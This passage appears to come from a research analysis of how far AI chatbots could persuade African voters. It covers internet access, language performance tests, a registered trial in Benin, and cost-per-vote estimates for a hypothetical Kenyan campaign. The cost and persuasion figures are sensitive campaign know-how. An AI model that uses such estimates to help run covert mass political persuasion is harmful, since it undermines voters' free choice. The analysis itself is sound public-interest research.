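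Looking things up is also harder on a cheap phone. In *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, the registration of a trial in Benin, Eke and colleagues (2026) note that small screens make it difficult to compare sources and that many people who go online only by phone rely on one or two apps. A single question to a chatbot can replace several searches. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that chatbots informed people about political issues as well as internet search did, even when researchers had told the chatbots to be persuasive. The benefit of chatbots might be greater where searching is harder.

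But better information rarely changed votes in the African field experiments, even in Burkina Faso, where surveyors talked to villagers one at a time. A party's chatbot would argue for a candidate, though, which those surveyors didn't do.

WhatsApp is an obvious way for parties to reach people. In Kenya, WhatsApp and Facebook are the most popular social media platforms, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*, so many voters wouldn't need to install anything. However, Meta decides who can run a chatbot on WhatsApp. Since January 2026 it has let AI companies offer general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp's business platform only where the law requires it. In October those places were Brazil, Türkiye and a number of European countries, but no African ones, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

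A party's bot that discusses only the party's manifesto might not count as a general-purpose assistant. But it could send a voter ordinary replies only within 24 hours of a message from that voter, and Meta has charged businesses for each of these replies since 1 October.

People might also trust a chatbot more than they trust a politician. Many Kenyans use AI. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* reports that 97.5% of surveyed internet users in Kenya had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest share among 54 countries. But people who answer such surveys are probably keener on technology than most Kenyans, and someone who uses AI to write emails may not trust it on politics.

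In an American experiment, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it told people that it was an AI or that it was human (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). The experiment therefore found no sign that people trust AI more or less than a person.

### Why it could be smaller

Most Kenyans may not be online. Wanjiku (2025), in *Urban youth lead Kenya's internet growth amid wide regional gaps*, reports an official figure of 35% of the population, and 59% of people aged 25 to 34, the most connected group. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) counts 27.4 million users, or about 48% of the population. Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the pandemic* found that access had doubled since 2018, but large gaps by income, education and location remained.

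Telephone surveys can overstate access to chatbots because they miss people without phones, who can't use chatbots. In a telephone survey of seven African countries, 82% of respondents regularly got news from social media, compared with 50% in Afrobarometer's larger survey of 38 countries, according to its *Africans are increasingly online* (2026).

Data is expensive too. Eke and colleagues report that a gigabyte costs people in Sub-Saharan Africa an average of 2.4% of their monthly income. A typed conversation uses a tiny fraction of a gigabyte, so the price matters mainly because it keeps people offline altogether. Voice conversations would use more data, but they might be the only option for voters who can't read well.

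Voters' loyalties also matter, and they were strong in Kenya's 2013 election. A Kenyan presidential race between familiar leaders may therefore resemble the race between Trump and Harris more than the Canadian election, where chatbots changed more people's choices. A parliamentary race between little-known candidates could be easier to influence.

### How good are chatbots in African languages?

Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots* tested four chatbots in November 2024, shortly before Ghana's election. Researchers asked each one 11 questions about registering, voting and results, in English and in Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga. Of the responses, 24% were fully correct, 11% were partly correct, 46% were wrong and 19% were refusals to answer.

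ChatGPT got 73% of the questions right in English and 18% in Akan. Claude got 55% right in English but 82% in both Akan and Dagbani. Each language had 11 questions, each asked once, so chance could explain much of that difference. No chatbot got anything right in Ga, and Gemini refused to answer 73% of the questions. AfricTivistes' *AI in elections and the challenge to information integrity* describes a similar test on Senegalese politics, in which some chatbots gave outdated or incomplete answers.

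Such mistakes could keep people from voting if they believed a wrong date or registration rule. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because a chatbot can persuade people with false claims. But it does need to write well, and in the Ghanaian test the chatbots' Ga and Ewe were often incoherent.

The best models have improved a great deal since then. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, averaged 81 in English and 67 across 14 African languages on seven language tasks. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* uses a different test, of general knowledge, and gives each model's score as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 94.0% and 87.0%. The questions are multiple-choice, so a high score shows that a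 model understands Yoruba but not that it can argue well in it.

Language models do worse in languages with less text online. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), people rated translations by four models, including GPT-4o, on a scale of up to 5. The models' average scores in Hausa ranged from 3.37 to 4.46, but the best in Fongbe, a language of Benin, was 2.20.

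Models also lack local knowledge. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about Nigeria's official statistics, such as birth rates and health figures. On average, the models answered 20% correctly in English and 11% in Yoruba, compared with about 50% on the same questions about Britain and the United States. Letting them answer the Yoruba questions in English hardly helped, so in most cases they didn't know the answer.

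Basic political facts are much less of a problem. Across all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 got 98% of English questions about politics right, but only 26% of those about statistics. The models answered from memory, and a campaign could fill the gaps by giving its chatbot documents to consult. Without those documents, a chatbot that argues mainly with facts might invent figures about a district's clinics, and people who use those clinics could notice.

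The language barrier is higher for operators who use open-weight models to avoid being banned by AI companies. On the Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 were 14 to 35% less accurate in Yoruba than in English. The open-weight models Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3 were 67 to 88% less accurate.

Language should therefore be a small obstacle to a well-funded campaign in English or Swahili, but a much larger one in Ga or Fongbe. Nigerian Pidgin seems fairly easy for the models, which lost less than 3 points of accuracy in it.

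### The trial in Benin

The trial that Eke and colleagues registered may be the first to show how access to a chatbot affects African voters. It began shortly before Benin's presidential election of 12 April 2026. The researchers planned to recruit about 3,000 students in person at two public universities and assign them at random to three equal groups:

- The first group gets no chatbot.
- The second gets a general-purpose AI chatbot on WhatsApp.
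- The third gets the same chatbot and a fact-checking one called AskVera.

The researchers pay for the AI tools and encourage students to use them by offering quizzes with rewards. Otherwise, students can use them as much or as little as they like. The outcomes include what students ask about, how much they know about politics, whether they voted and for whom, and how much they trust institutions. The registration lists the trial as ongoing until June 2027, and no results appear to be public yet.

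This trial tests the effect of access to a general chatbot that nobody has instructed to support a candidate. Students can ask it about football or their coursework. Any effects on votes could cancel out, because one student may learn something that favours the government and another something that favours its opponents. A finding of no effect on vote choice would therefore be weak evidence about a chatbot that a party had instructed to win votes.

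The trial could also miss a fairly large effect. With 1,000 students per group, it can reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more in a choice that would otherwise be evenly split. If only half the students used the chatbot, it would have to change the votes of about 12% of its users to produce that difference. The students had the chatbot for only ten days before the vote, and Les Démocrates, the main opposition party, had no candidate in the race.

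The records of how students use the chatbot may be the most valuable result. They should show how often young Beninese with free access to an AI ask it about politics. That rate will probably overstate how often the whole electorate would ask, because the students are better educated than most voters and the quizzes give them a reason to ask.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that an American campaign would spend $48 to $74 to persuade one voter by chatbot, compared with $100 by advertising. They started with an experiment in which a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of each effect remained.

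They assumed that an advert would have only 1% of this lasting effect outside a survey, or 0.05 points, because real viewers pay less attention. At that rate, persuading one person takes 2,000 views, which cost $100 at $50 per thousand.

They kept the full 5 percentage points for the chatbot, so 20 conversations persuade one person. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to it.

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
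|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advert on Meta's platforms, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Participants from a paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the AI model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and the rest of the money went on finding people and paying them. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen by only $1. Getting people to talk to the chatbot is expensive because most ignore the invitation. The advert with the $1 reward reached 8,253 people, and only 73 of them (0.9%) wrote to the chatbot at least twice.

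This also limits how many votes a campaign can win. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes. Showing the paid invitation to half of all American adults would yield about 57,000 votes.

The comparison with advertising depends heavily on the assumption that adverts keep only 1% of their survey effect in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts for this figure and used the lowest answer, although the median was 14%. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. At these prices, adverts are cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods if the adverts keep more than about 2% of their survey effect.

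Newer models make chatbots look more cost-effective, but not by enough to be conclusive. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by about 20 points. If the same share of that effect lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $31 and $47.

### What would change in Kenya or Nigeria

Recruiting people to talk to a chatbot would probably cost less in Africa than in richer countries. Online adverts tend to be cheaper in poorer countries, and a smaller reward might be enough, given how little most of Kenya's paid influencers earn. But a party that pays voters to talk to its chatbot could be breaking bribery laws.

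Running the model would cost more than in English, because AI companies charge by the token and African languages need more tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) shows that, with one of OpenAI's systems for splitting text into tokens, the same text needs about 1.4 times as many tokens in Hausa as in English, 1.5 times in Swahili, 1.9 times in Yoruba and 7.4 times in Amharic. A conversation that costs 5 cents in English would cost about 8 cents in Swahili and 37 cents in Amharic. The Amharic price could matter if recruiting a person cost only 50 cents, but the Swahili price would hardly matter.

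The alternatives would differ too. An American campaign might buy YouTube adverts, while a Kenyan or Nigerian one might send bulk texts or pay influencers. The Kenyan electoral commission's 2013 experiment gained about one extra voter for every 1,200 texts. At an assumed price of one US cent per text, a party texting its own strongholds would pay about $12 per extra voter.

### An estimate for Kenya

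Suppose one party had used a chatbot in Kenya's August 2022 presidential election. According to the official results, about 14.2 million people cast valid votes, and William Ruto beat Raila Odinga by about 233,000 votes.

The number of votes gained is the number of voters multiplied by the share who are online, the share of those who hold a conversation, the effect on vote choice, and the share of the effect that lasts until polling day. The table then subtracts the votes the same money would have gained if spent another way. The last column shows how many votes the high case would gain if only that row's input took its low value.

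| Input | Low case | High case | Basis | High case with this input low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid votes | 14.2 million | 14.2 million | Official 2022 result | |
| Share online | 35% | 60% | Low: official figure for all ages. High: assumed, because adults use the internet more than children | 7,160 |
| Share who hold a conversation | 0.2% | 5% | Assumed; 0.9% in the American test with a reward | 490 |
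| Effect on vote choice | 1.4 points | 7.2 points | American and Canadian results, assumed to apply in Kenya | 2,390 |
| Share that lasts | 25% | 40% | American and British results after about a month, assumed to apply in Kenya | 7,670 |
| **Votes gained** | **35** | **12,270** | | |
| Cost per conversation | $3 | $0.50 | Assumed | |
| Votes the same money would buy | 2,485 | 2,130 | Low: texts at $12 a vote. High: adverts at $100 a vote | |
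| **Marginal uplift** | **−2,450** | **10,140** | | |

In the low case, the party spends about $30,000 on 9,940 conversations and gains 35 votes, far fewer than it could have gained with text messages. In the high case, it spends $213,000 on 426,000 conversations and gains about 12,300 votes, or less than 0.1% of the total. If all of these votes came from the rival, the gap between the candidates would change by about 24,500, roughly a tenth of Ruto's margin.

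A chatbot could have changed the result of a closer election. In the high case, it gains more votes than the roughly 8,000 by which Uhuru Kenyatta avoided a run-off in 2013.

Even in the high case, the chatbot may not be the better way to spend the money. At $12 a vote, text messages would have brought in 17,750 voters for the same $213,000. The chatbot could still be worth more, because winning a voter from the rival changes the margin by two votes, while getting a supporter to turn out changes it by one.

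The share of people who hold a conversation affects the estimate most. Lowering it to 0.2% cuts the high case from 12,270 votes to 490, while lowering any other input leaves at least 2,390. At the American advert's 0.9%, the high case would be about 2,200 votes. The range for this input is wide partly because there are no Kenyan data to narrow it.

A chatbot would have had to win about 117,000 voters from Ruto to overturn the 2022 result. To do that, it would have had to talk to about 48% of online voters, with the other high-case inputs unchanged. To force a run-off, it would have had to win about 70,000 votes, which would have meant talking to 28% of online voters.

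The governing party would have found it much harder to get nearly half of Kenya's online voters to talk to its chatbot than to pay for the conversations. At 50 cents each, the 4 million conversations needed to overturn the result would have cost about $2 million, a third of what the party reportedly paid Cambridge Analytica in 2017.
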